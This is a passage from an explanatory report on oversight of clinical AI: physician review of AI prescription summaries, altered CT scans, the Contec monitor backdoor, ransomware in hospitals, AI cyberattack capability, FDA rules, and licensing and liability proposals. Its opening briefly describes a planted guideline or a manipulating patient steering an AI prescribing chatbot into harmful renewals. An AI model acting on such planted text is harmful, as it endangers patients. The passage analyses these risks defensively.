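A reviewer with the original record could find the exposure in the last case. In the second, she could look for the specialists' names and discover that nobody had signed the note. A reviewer who sees only the summary can catch a crude attack, such as a tripled opioid dose, but her approval is weak protection against a subtle one.

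If an attacker has changed the findings themselves, for example by replacing a high potassium result with a normal one, the physician needs to check the record against a source the attacker could not reach, such as the laboratory's own system, a repeat test or the patient. Phoning the patient works well when a stranger has planted the text, but a patient who is manipulating the chatbot himself will confirm what the note says, so the pharmacy's dispensing history is then the better check.

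Access to the original record also affects how well spot-checks work. Suppose one planted guideline leads to 10 harmful renewals in a month, and physicians review a random 10 percent of all renewals. If they recognise one in five of the harmful cases they review from the summary, they have about an 18 percent chance of discovering the problem (1 − 0.98¹⁰). If reading the record lets them recognise four in five, the chance rises to about 57 percent (1 − 0.92¹⁰). These recognition rates are invented, but with rates like these a clinic could gain more from giving reviewers the record than from doubling the sample, which would raise the chance from 18 percent to only about 34 percent.

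A clinic could display the source, date and author next to each statement in the summary, so that a physician reviewing a renewal need only open the document that changes the treatment instead of the full record. The record system would have to supply those details, because a manipulated model could invent them.

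## Altered scans, vulnerable devices and hospital cyberattacks

Checking an AI's summary against the original scan protects a patient only if the scan is genuine. An attacker inside a hospital's network might change the scan, take over the bedside monitor or shut down the computers. The evidence about altered scans comes from experiments. US agencies disclosed serious weaknesses in one brand of bedside monitor but knew of nobody harmed as a result. Shutdowns have already harmed patients, and researchers have estimated how many more patients die during them.

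### Cancers added to and removed from CT scans

In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) used an AI image generator to add lung cancers to CT scans of healthy people and to erase them from scans of people who had cancer. The scans were read by three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, and by a program that had won a $1 million competition for diagnosing lung cancer.

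In the first test, the radiologists read 80 scans without knowing that some had been altered. The researchers had added cancer to 30, removed it from 30 and left 20 unchanged. After learning of the attack, the radiologists tried to identify the fake and erased tumours in 20 more scans. The paper gives slightly different results in different places, so the table shows ranges.

| Alteration | Radiologists deceived, before the warning | Radiologists deceived, after the warning |
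|---|---|---|
| Cancer added | 99% | 60–70% |
| Cancer removed | 90–96% | 87–90% |

The radiologists diagnosed the untouched scans in the first test almost perfectly, so lack of skill does not explain these errors. They thought about a third of the added cancers needed an immediate biopsy or operation. The program did no better, diagnosing cancer in all 30 patients with an added tumour and missing it in 26 of the 30 whose tumours the researchers had erased. If a radiologist had used it as a second opinion, its result would usually have matched her own diagnosis.

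The warning helped the radiologists detect added cancers, which gave them a suspicious object to examine, but made little difference with erased cancers, where they had to notice that something was missing. They also called some genuine findings fake and had little confidence in their answers. Mirsky and colleagues therefore thought that a radiologist who suspected tampering might decide not to report it.

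Erasing a cancer from a scan is probably more dangerous to a patient's health than adding a fake one. A fake cancer frightens the patient and may lead to a needless procedure, but a biopsy or a second scan could expose it. If a real cancer is erased, the patient goes home and nobody has a reason to order another test.

The figures after the warning come from only three radiologists and 20 scans. In a hospital, a radiologist could also compare the scan with an earlier one. But Mirsky and colleagues showed in 2019 that the threat was practical by intercepting and altering scans inside a working hospital during a security test. Its network did not encrypt the scans. The hospital's imaging software supplier, which had more than 2,000 installations, told them its customers did not use encryption because "it is not common practice".

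### Can radiologists recognise AI-generated images?

Image generators have improved greatly since 2019. In March 2026 the journal Radiology published a study led by Mickael Tordjman of Mount Sinai in New York. Its 17 radiologists, from six countries, reviewed 264 X-rays, half of them synthetic, according to Iversen (2026), in *Deepfake X-rays challenge radiologists and AI detection, study finds*. Some of the fakes came from ChatGPT and showed various parts of the body. The rest were chest X-rays from RoentGen, a model developed at Stanford, as the radiology news site AuntMinnie explains in *Can you spot a ‘deepfake’ x-ray?*

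Only 41 percent of the radiologists noticed anything unusual about the AI-generated images before they knew the purpose of the study, according to the urgent-care journal JUCM. Once they knew that some images were fake, they sorted real from fake with an average accuracy of more than 70 percent, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. Healthcare in Europe reports that individual radiologists scored between 62 and 78 percent on the RoentGen chest X-rays, and four language models scored between 52 and 89 percent. Radiologists with more years of experience did no better.

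In a Clinical Radiology study that included other kinds of image besides CT, radiologists recognised 75 percent of AI-generated images and correctly accepted 83.4 percent of real ones, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images*. They did best with X-rays (91 percent) and ultrasound (88 percent), and worse with MRI (77 percent) and CT (70 percent), the type of scan Mirsky and colleagues altered.

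Those rates would be of little use in a hospital where fakes are rare. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 images are fake. Radiologists would recognise seven or eight of them but would also suspect about 1,660 genuine images. If they repeated every suspect scan, they would rescan more than 200 patients unnecessarily for each fake they caught. The task may also be harder than these studies suggest, because they used entirely synthetic images, whereas an attacker could change one small area of a real scan.

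In Tordjman's study, the radiologists correctly identified what the images showed about 92 percent of the time, whether the image was real or fake. Accurate reading normally protects patients, but a radiologist who accurately reads a fake scan will reach the false diagnosis, as good diagnostic software would.

Review by a radiologist alone is therefore not a defence against false data. Like a physician with a falsified laboratory result, the radiologist needs a source that the attacker has not changed, such as an earlier scan. The scanner can also attach a digital signature, a code that no longer matches if someone alters the image afterwards. Software can check the signature on every image, which no radiologist could do, but this would not reveal tampering inside the scanner before it signed the image.

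### The Contec patient monitors

On January 30, 2025, the FDA and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned hospitals about the CMS8000, a patient monitor made by the Chinese company Contec, which Epsimed sells as the MN-120. The monitor shows a patient's heart trace, blood oxygen, blood pressure, temperature and breathing.

CISA's *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor* (2025) describes a hidden function in a patient monitor that could fetch files from an outside internet address and use them to replace the monitor's software. The address belonged to a university with no evident connection to Contec or to any hospital. Someone who controlled it might have been able to take over the monitor and alter its settings or data. The monitor could also send patient information to the same address. In CISA's test on a simulated network, the monitor began transmitting an invented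 patient's details and sensor readings as soon as it started.

According to the FDA's *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* (2025), an attacker might exploit every vulnerable monitor on a network at the same time. By contrast, an attacker had to be near the patient to exploit the older MiniMed insulin pumps.

Security researchers disagreed about whether the function was a deliberate backdoor, a concealed way into the device. CISA considered it very unlikely to be a normal software update mechanism, because it neither checked the new files nor recorded what it had replaced. According to SC Media's *Backdoor in Contec CMS8000 monitors may allow faulty patient readings*, other researchers concluded that it was an insecure design and not a backdoor, but still thought it put patients and hospital networks at great risk. The answer matters to a hospital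 deciding whether to trust Contec's other products, but an attacker could exploit the weakness in a monitor already connected to a patient whether or not it was deliberate.

The FDA knew of no cyberattack, injury or death connected with the monitors. It advised patients and hospitals to do the following:

- If the monitor relies on remote monitoring, unplug it and stop using it.
- Otherwise, disconnect the network cable, switch off any wireless connection and use the monitor only at the bedside.
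- If the wireless connection cannot be switched off, stop using the monitor.

The agency also told clinicians to look for differences between the readings and the patient's condition, much as people with diabetes are advised to compare a glucose reading with how they feel. A nurse who sees a patient chatting while the screen shows no heartbeat will know the equipment is wrong. She is less likely to notice a falsely normal blood pressure reading in a patient who has begun to bleed internally, unless she measures the pressure herself. A nurse watching the readings from another room, or software analysing them, could not make even the first comparison without seeing the patient.

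CISA tested two new versions of Contec's software in late 2024, both meant to fix the problem, and found that the more recent one still contained the hidden function. A patch released by July 2025 removed the monitor's networking entirely. This closes the connection but also prevents staff from watching several patients from one desk. Hospitals that relied on central monitoring therefore need other monitors or more staff at the bedside.

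### Deaths and delays during ransomware attacks

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a hospital out of its systems so that attackers can demand payment to restore access. In *Hacked to Pieces*, Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026) measured its effects by linking a database of attacks to claims from Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people and some younger people with disabilities. Patient numbers at the attacked hospitals fell by 17 to 24 percent in the first week and recovered within three weeks. Among patients already in hospital when an attack began, in-hospital deaths rose by 34 to 38 percent, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026).

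An earlier working paper of the same name, by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, covers 74 attacks on 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021. It found that deaths at the affected hospitals rose by 12 per 1,000 patients relative to hospitals that were attacked later, on top of a usual rate of about 33. Relative to other hospitals in the same state, the increase was 7.7 per 1,000, which fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

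The increase was larger in the 31 attacks in which hospitals turned ambulances away or delayed planned care, which makes it more likely that the disruption caused the deaths. The increase was also larger among Black patients, at about 2.2 percentage points. However, the working paper found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge. The harm may have been concentrated in the days of the outage, or some of the patients who died may already have been close to death.

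The study did not include younger patients with private insurance. Neprash told New Hampshire Public Radio (2023) that dying in hospital was "still a really unlikely event", though more likely for someone admitted during an attack.

Cyberattacks on hospitals also affect neighbouring hospitals. In 2021, ransomware disrupted four hospitals for a month. A study in JAMA Network Open found that two neighbouring emergency departments had more patients, longer waits and more stroke cases during that time, according to the American Hospital Association (2023). *Ransomware Attacks, ED Visits and Inpatient Admissions in Targeted and Nearby Hospitals* (Abouk and Powell, 2024) cites a 15 percent increase in emergency department activity. The JAMA Network Open study did not name the attacked hospitals, but Michigan Public (2023) reports that the time and place point to Scripps, a hospital group in San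 Diego.

A longer ambulance journey or wait can mean more brain damage for someone having a stroke. The San Diego study recorded crowding and delay, but not how many patients suffered lasting harm. Across all 74 attacks, McGlave and colleagues found that nearby hospitals took in almost all the displaced emergency patients without a detectable rise in their own death rates.

### Staff who can work without the system

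When a hospital's computers are down, it depends on people who can examine patients, choose treatments and write instructions by hand. McGlave and colleagues quote an employee of Universal Health Services, an American hospital chain hit by a cyberattack in 2020: "We are using paper for everything." Staff could not open patients' files, X-rays or CT scans. During an attack on another chain in 2022, emergency nurses in Washington State called 911 because they could not cope with the number of patients.

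These hospitals kept their clinicians, and the working paper found no unusual change in staffing during attacks. Deaths rose anyway, so having staff who can use paper records does not remove the danger. The study has no comparison group of hospitals without such staff, so it cannot show how many deaths they prevented. But when records are lost, a physician can still ask a patient what is wrong and treat them, while software that depends on those records cannot.

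The loss would be greater where AI has replaced clinicians. Suppose a prescription service handles 1,000 renewals a day and employs only enough physicians to check a 10 percent sample. An attack then shuts down its software for three weeks. If renewing a prescription by hand takes as long as checking one, the physicians can handle 100 requests a day, or 2,100 of the 21,000 that arrive. Emergency refills from pharmacists would help some of the other patients. A service whose physicians approved every renewal before the attack would be slower without its software, but it would have enough physicians to keep operating.

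Having enough physicians is not sufficient if they have lost the habit of deciding without software. They also need patient information, such as a recent printed list of each patient's drugs, allergies and test results, to put urgent cases first. They would find out what else is missing by practicing regularly without the software.

Keeping spare clinicians is expensive, and only about 4 percent of American hospitals experienced an attack in the six years of the study. Where clinicians are scarce, an AI service may not have replaced any. The stronger reason to keep some clinicians in reserve is that many clinics may use the same AI. Patients turned away from one attacked hospital could usually go to another, but if an attack stopped a system that every clinic in a region relied on, there might be nowhere else to send them.

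### AI's growing skill at cyberattacks

AI may also make hospitals easier to attack. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, measures how long a hacking task would take a human expert and how often AI can complete it alone. Its May 2026 analysis, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 percent of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

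In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Over a year, task length would grow nearly threefold at the first rate and nearly sixfold at the second. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends. Mythos Preview also completed both of the institute's simulated attacks on organisations' networks, one in 6 of 10 attempts and the other in 3 of 10.

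These tests do not show that AI can shut down a hospital. The simulated networks were small and had no active defences, and the model was given initial access to them. AISI says it does not know how well the results carry over to defended systems. But it also limited how much computing the models could use in the timed tasks, so those results understate what the models can do with more.

The trend makes the absence of known harm less reassuring for hospitals. Nobody is known to have harmed a patient through the Contec monitors or the old MiniMed pumps, but attackers may have lacked the skill, the time or a reason to try. If AI reduces the skill and time needed, more people could exploit weaknesses like these. Manufacturers can use the same models to find flaws first, but this helps patients only if someone can then repair or replace the device.

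### Section 524B and the FDA's guidance

Congress enacted section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in December 2022, according to Morgan Lewis' *From Vulnerability to Violation* (2025). The section makes security a condition of marketing connected medical devices in the United States. It applies to "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The FDA interprets this definition broadly, so a device with Bluetooth or a USB port can qualify even if its maker never intended it to be connected to the internet.

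A company that applies to market such a device has three main duties.

- **Plan for flaws.** It must give the FDA a plan to find and address security weaknesses after the device is on sale, within a reasonable time. The plan has to include a way to handle and disclose weaknesses that outsiders report.
- **Build in security.** It must design and maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure.
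- **List the software.** It must provide a software bill of materials, a list of the components in the device's software. When someone discovers a flaw in a widely used component, the list helps a hospital find out which of its devices contain it.

The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), issued on February 3, explains how companies can meet these duties. It replaced a June 2025 version, and DLA Piper (2026) describes the changes as minor ones made to match new rules on manufacturing quality. The guidance is not binding, though the duties in the law are. It recommends that companies try to break into their own devices, state how independent the testers were from the designers, and set a timetable for releasing repairs. It also suggests that companies consider telling users when security support will end and whether the device has a backup mode, which a hospital needs to know to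 plan for an outage.

Such testing might have exposed the hidden function in the Contec monitor before hospitals bought it. But the duties begin when a company applies to the FDA, so the section does little about older equipment already in use. It also doesn't cover AI software that companies don't have to submit to the FDA as a medical device.

Section 524B also does not govern a hospital's own network, which ransomware can disable even if every monitor and pump is secure. McGlave and colleagues recommend minimum security standards for hospitals and a requirement that they plan for attacks. Such a plan could specify which staff would take over from an AI system and what records they would have.

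## Laws and proposals on AI that acts without a clinician

In the United States, the federal government regulates medical products and the states license the people who practise medicine. The FDA decides whether a company may sell a pacemaker or a diagnostic program, while a state board decides whether a doctor may prescribe and can revoke her licence if she prescribes badly. Software that renews prescriptions is a product that does a licensed person's work, so it falls partly under both systems but fits neither well.

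Bressman (2026) argues in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* that software like Doctronic's meets the FDA's definition of a medical device. Utah and Doctronic maintain that prescribing is part of the practice of medicine, which the states control. When Bressman wrote in April 2026, the FDA had not commented publicly on the pilot, and Doctronic said it had not been in contact with the agency.

Federal law also allows pharmacists to dispense a prescription drug only on the order of a licensed practitioner. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) lists this requirement among the federal rules that Utah cannot change. This may be one reason prescriptions in the Utah pilots carry a clinician's name even when software makes the decision.

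With no comprehensive federal law on medical AI, states have written their own. Legislators introduced more than 280 bills on AI in health care in the first half of 2026, and 33 had become law in 22 states by the end of July (Tanner, 2026, *States split on regulating AI in medicine*).

### The FDA's test for exempt software

In 2016 Congress removed some software that supports clinical decisions from the legal definition of a device, so its makers do not need the FDA's permission to sell it. Hooper Lundy, a law firm, quotes the statute. To be exempt, software must meet four conditions:

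1. It does not analyse medical images or signals from a diagnostic device or sensor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports a health care professional's decisions or gives her recommendations.
4. It enables her to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she does not have to rely primarily on the software.

Eye-screening software fails the first condition because it analyzes photographs, and an automated insulin pump fails it because it uses sensor readings. A program that shows a physician "renew lisinopril: potassium normal in March, blood pressure at target" could pass because she can look up both results, but one that shows only "safe to renew" probably could not.

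The fourth condition requires that the software be meant to make clinician review possible, but a company does not have to show that busy clinicians actually do the review. Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026) gives the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hospitals used as decision support without FDA clearance. In an outside study, the model missed 67 percent of patients who had sepsis.

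The FDA revised its interpretation in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026). It had previously expected exempt software to offer a choice of options. According to Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, the agency now more explicitly permits a single recommendation. Hooper Lundy explains that the FDA will not enforce device rules against such software when only one option is clinically appropriate. Companies therefore don't need to pad a list with options no doctor would choose. A single recommendation may also encourage automation bias, because a physician can accept it without comparing it with alternatives.

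The agency also now considers time pressure under the fourth condition instead of the third, reasoning that a clinician who must act at once may be unable to review the basis for the software's recommendations. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) concludes that the overall approach to urgent decisions is the same, and that companies still don't know which decisions count as urgent. According to the National Law Review, the FDA will also consider the software's level of automation under the fourth condition.

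Software that acts without a clinician cannot meet the third or fourth condition, because no professional receives a recommendation or reviews its basis. By law, software meant to diagnose or treat is then a device, and its maker needs the FDA's authorisation. In practice, the FDA has to choose to enforce this, and a company can describe its chatbot as a source of information rather than a medical product. The FDA's summary of the guidance confirms that its device policies still apply to software for patients and caregivers, but Covington notes that the new guidance offers no help in classifying such tools.

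The FDA can clear at least some chatbots as medical devices. In June 2026 the company UpDoc announced that the FDA had cleared the first device in which a language model deals directly with patients, according to Oxeon's *Are Doctors Getting Replaced?* UpDoc's chief executive, Sharif Vakili, was one of the researchers in the Stanford trial of a voice assistant for insulin. According to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* (2026), the FDA sought comments in August on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, and Senator Bill Cassidy has since published a draft bill that would let the agency evaluate software changes on a rolling basis.

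### The federal bill to let AI prescribe

A bill before the U.S. Congress, the *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (H.R. 238), would allow AI to qualify as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs. The state would have to authorise the AI, and the FDA would have to approve, clear or authorise it. According to LegisLetter's *H.R. 238*, the state would have to do so by statute for the specific drug, so it could allow AI to prescribe lisinopril but not a blood thinner.

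Representative David Schweikert introduced H.R. 238 in January 2025. It was still in a House committee in late July 2026, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 238 (119th) Bill Overview*. A similar bill he introduced in 2023 never left committee.

The bill does not specify which drugs or settings it covers, or whether a physician must review the prescriptions, according to ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025). The FDA could set such limits product by product, as it did when it restricted IDx-DR to one disease and one model of camera. The bill would give AI prescribers a clear basis in federal law, but supporters of pilots like Utah's might find it less helpful than it sounds because it would also require FDA authorisation, which Doctronic started without.

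### State waivers

A state can grant a waiver much faster than Congress can pass a law, but a waiver has a narrower effect. Holland & Knight explains that Utah has agreed only to not enforce certain professional conduct rules against the companies and some of their clinicians, and only for the service each agreement describes. Federal law still applies, patients can still sue, and the professional standard of care does not change.

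Each company also has its own conditions. Nolla's physicians must agree with at least 95 percent of its software's acne prescriptions before the state reduces their review, and the software must not miss any case that should go straight to a physician. Doctronic's agreement contains no such pass mark. Nolla's second condition is more useful because physician agreement alone is weak evidence of safety.

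### Licensing AI like a doctor

*A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (JAMA, April 2026), by Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel, proposes a federal licence for AI that makes decisions about care without a clinician reviewing each case. They consider the FDA's rules for drugs and devices "ill suited to adaptive, general-purpose systems", as quoted in Axios' *AI doctors without guardrails* (2026). In an interview with Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, Bergman illustrated the proposal with the example of a rural clinic that has lost most of its physicians.

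- **Examinations.** The AI would have to score at least as well as the median recent human candidate on all three parts of the US medical licensing examination, and on any relevant specialty examination.
- **Supervised practice.** It would then treat a set number of patients at the clinic while clinicians reviewed its cases, much as a junior doctor trains in a hospital.
- **A limited licence.** If it did well, it could perform defined tasks in that setting. It might take histories and recommend next steps, for instance, but need a clinician to prescribe.
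- **Renewal.** The licence would last one or two years, with monitoring throughout.

A new office in the US health department would run the scheme, fees from developers would pay for it, and the office's decisions would bind the states. Bergman does not name particular failures that would end a licence early. Under an earlier proposal by Bressman and three colleagues, however, a system would be switched off if its performance fell below set thresholds, according to Penn LDI.

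The examinations are the weakest part of the plan. Bressman, who also favours licensing, thinks they are no longer a meaningful test, because a model can pass and still invent facts or tell patients what they want to hear. In the Oxford study, models that did well on written scenarios were of little help to the people who consulted them. Supervised practice is a better test, but its value depends on the number of patients and the reviewers' ability to notice errors. Emanuel later argued that physician approval is likely to make AI's decisions worse. That is compatible with supervised practice if review is only a temporary test, but poor reviewers could still fail a good system or pass a bad one.

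A company can replace its AI model overnight, much faster than a doctor changes. James Hennessy, a lawyer quoted in Managed Healthcare Executive's *Agentic AI may take humans out of the loop* (2026), says that a system the FDA approves in January might work quite differently by July. A licence renewed every year or two would need a rule about which updates require a new test.

The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by the technology investor Joe Lonsdale, has written a model bill for states that would make a licence much easier to get. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes the September version. A company would first receive a provisional licence for two years. If the state did not decide on its application within 90 days, the company would get this licence automatically by swearing that it met the requirements. It would get a full licence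 once its AI performed at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". Any rule that materially restricted what AI providers may do would need a two-thirds vote of an advisory board appointed by the governor.

A deadline protects companies from a regulator that never answers. But with automatic approval, an understaffed agency could license a system nobody there had evaluated, and the two-thirds rule would make it hard to tighten the limits after problems appeared. Legislators in Idaho and Iowa introduced earlier versions in 2026, and neither passed. Lonsdale is also a main funder of Certuma, a company that hopes to sell the first independent AI physician, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Inside the Trump-backed push to bring AI doctors into American medicine*.

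Abu Dhabi published a framework for authorising AI clinicians in October 2026. The evidence it requires depends on the clinical activities the system would perform, but physician oversight remains at every level, according to WAM's *The Department of Health* (2026).

### State restrictions

Other states have restricted what AI can do without a clinician. An Illinois law prohibits it from delivering psychotherapy or making treatment decisions without a licensed clinician's supervision, and Nevada bans AI systems that present themselves as mental health providers, according to the Cato Institute's *AI in Clinical Practice*. What such laws cover depends heavily on what counts as therapy. Grow Therapy tells its AI coach not to diagnose or to handle a crisis, but a client who discusses panic attacks with it every night may see little difference between that and therapy.

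California's new law covers more of medicine. From January 2027, health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices may not use AI to independently perform any clinical function that the law reserves for a licensed person. They must also take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgement when AI informs care, according to Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026).

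Under a strict reading, the ban might apply to autonomous eye screening, since the software makes a diagnosis that no clinician checks. A clinic could argue that the family doctor still reviews the result and decides whether to refer the patient. Regulators or courts may have to decide whether the ban covers AI screening, which has helped patients who would otherwise have gone without an eye examination.

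States can also use their existing licensing laws. In May 2026, Pennsylvania took legal action against Character.AI, alleging that its chatbot illegally presented itself as a licensed medical professional. Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026) describes this as the first such action by a medical board in the country.

The Cato Institute, which favours free markets, opposes bans because it holds that adults have a right to choose whom or what they consult. It also opposes FDA approval and state licences for AI because it expects established companies and professions to use them against new competitors. It would require clinicians to disclose when they use AI. Disclosure respects patients' choices but does little to help them judge the quality of the advice.

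### Human oversight in the EU

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware that they may rely too much on its output (automation bias).

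The EU AI Act classes two kinds of medical AI as high-risk. The first is AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs an independent assessment under EU device law. This includes most software sold to guide diagnosis or treatment. The second is AI that sorts emergency patients by urgency. A general chatbot is not a medical device in Europe if its maker does not intend it for medical use, even if many people ask it about their symptoms.

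The EU has postponed these duties. The rules now apply from December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists directly, including emergency triage, and from August 2, 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review gives both dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight suited to a system's risks, autonomy and setting, and does not require a clinician to approve each decision. Having someone monitor the system and intervene when needed may be enough. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but the article has no such rule for medical AI.

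The hospital or clinic also has duties under Article 26. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, as Cognizant explains. These requirements resemble the conditions for meaningful oversight proposed by van de Sande and colleagues, but Article 26 does not specify how much time a reviewer must have. Awareness of automation bias offers only modest protection, since planted errors misled even the trained physicians in the Pakistani trial.

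### Should the law rely on individual clinicians?

W. Nicholson Price II argues that American law relies too much on clinicians to check medical AI. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* summarises his argument. The FDA leaves clinicians to check each recommendation from exempt software. Hospitals are supposed to test AI on their own patients, but smaller ones lack the staff and rely on the same clinicians, who often lack the time or expertise to find the errors.

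Some faults are almost impossible to detect by looking at one patient at a time. In one of Price's examples, an algorithm for detecting pneumonia on X-rays had learned features of the hospital where its developers built it, and it failed at other hospitals. A doctor at one of those other hospitals would see only a series of plausible results, some of them wrong. Someone comparing results from several hospitals would be much more likely to find the fault.

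For now, Price wants regulators and hospitals to give reviewing clinicians a clear and limited role, with training and support. In the longer term, he wants the FDA to require companies to test how their software performs with minimal clinical oversight. He also wants experts to check random samples after the software goes on sale. Such tests would provide evidence missing from most of the trials of physicians working with AI. Clinicians would still be needed in some cases, because software that performs well on complete records may fail when a patient leaves something out.

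At its 2026 annual meeting, the American Medical Association adopted a policy that AI should be an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker. Its chief executive, John Whyte, said that patients deserve decisions guided by a physician who understands their individual needs. On accountability, Nonalgorithmic argues that a board can discipline a doctor and ask her to explain her choice, but can only fine a company or revoke its licence.

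The American Medical Association has since become more open to AI with clinical authority. In October it published a framework under which AI could earn that authority "through evidence" and keep it by performing well, according to Kallur in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*. The framework would license AI for a defined task, but not to practise medicine. This is close to the limited licence that Bergman and his co-authors want, although the framework is not binding.

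In November the AMA also decided to seek laws protecting physicians from liability when they decline to use AI or reject its advice, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. Such laws would help a thyroid specialist who fears a lawsuit for overriding a false alarm. They would be harder to defend if they also protected doctors who carelessly rejected correct advice.

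### Who would pay for one harmful prescription?

Suppose the software renews the 62-year-old woman's lisinopril although a recent blood test in her record shows dangerously high potassium. She collapses and survives with lasting heart damage. Whom she could sue depends on the arrangement under which the software renewed the prescription.

| Arrangement | Most likely defendant | Main difficulty for her |
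|---|---|---|
| A physician approves the AI's draft | The physician and her employer | Showing that a careful physician would have noticed the test |
| State waiver, no approval | The AI company | Courts have not settled what the company owes her |
| H.R. 238 | The AI company | The bill does not assign liability |
| Licence proposed in JAMA | The clinic using the AI, perhaps with the developer | Deciding how to divide the blame |
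| Cicero Institute's model bill | The licensed company | A possible cap on damages |
| California's restrictions | The clinic that let AI act alone | Showing that the breach caused her injury |
| EU law | The software's maker | Showing that the software was defective |

The first arrangement is the most familiar, and possibly the least fair to the physician if she had only seconds to read the chart. In its October brief on liability, the AMA proposed dividing responsibility according to each party's authority, information and ability to prevent the harm. The developer would be liable for software that ignored a potassium result, the clinic for using it without checking that it could read laboratory results, and the physician for judgement she could realistically exercise. According to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026), the AMA also objects to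 indemnification clauses, which are contract terms that can pass the cost of a claim from one party to another. Without limits on these clauses, a clinic might pay for the developer's error.

A patient treated by AI under a waiver could sue, but would have little precedent to rely on. Michelle Mello of Stanford told Marketplace, in *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), that courts had not decided whether the company behind an AI prescriber has the responsibility that a doctor who signs a prescription normally has, mostly because nobody had asked them to.

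H.R. 238 would accept several types of FDA permission, and the type could affect a harmed patient's legal claim. In Riegel v. Medtronic (2008), the US Supreme Court held that patients generally cannot use state law to challenge the safety of a device that has passed premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review. Devices cleared by easier routes usually lack this protection, so patients harmed by software with premarket approval might have weaker claims than those harmed by less thoroughly reviewed software.

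Bergman says that the institution using a licensed AI should carry "real responsibility". *From Software to Practitioner* (Dattani, 2025) reports that the earlier proposal by Bressman and colleagues would move liability from the supervising clinician and institution towards the developer as the AI became more independent. Liability would then follow control more closely than under a fixed rule, because a clinician who no longer sees the AI's decisions cannot correct them.

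The Cicero Institute's bill would help the woman by recognising a provider–patient relationship between her and the company, which is normally the starting point for a malpractice claim. However, it would not automatically hold the company's medical director liable for the AI's output, and it would cap the pain-and-suffering damages owed by companies in a state sandbox. If she is retired and has no lost wages to claim, those damages could make up most of her compensation.

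In Europe, the revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so its maker can be liable for a defect even if it was not careless. The woman would still have to show that the software was defective, which should be possible if it ignored a test result it had been given. Her case would be much weaker if she had been harmed by daily ibuprofen that she never mentioned. A company could say that its chatbot had asked about other drugs, and a doctor could offer the same defense, so under any of these arrangements the woman might receive no compensation.
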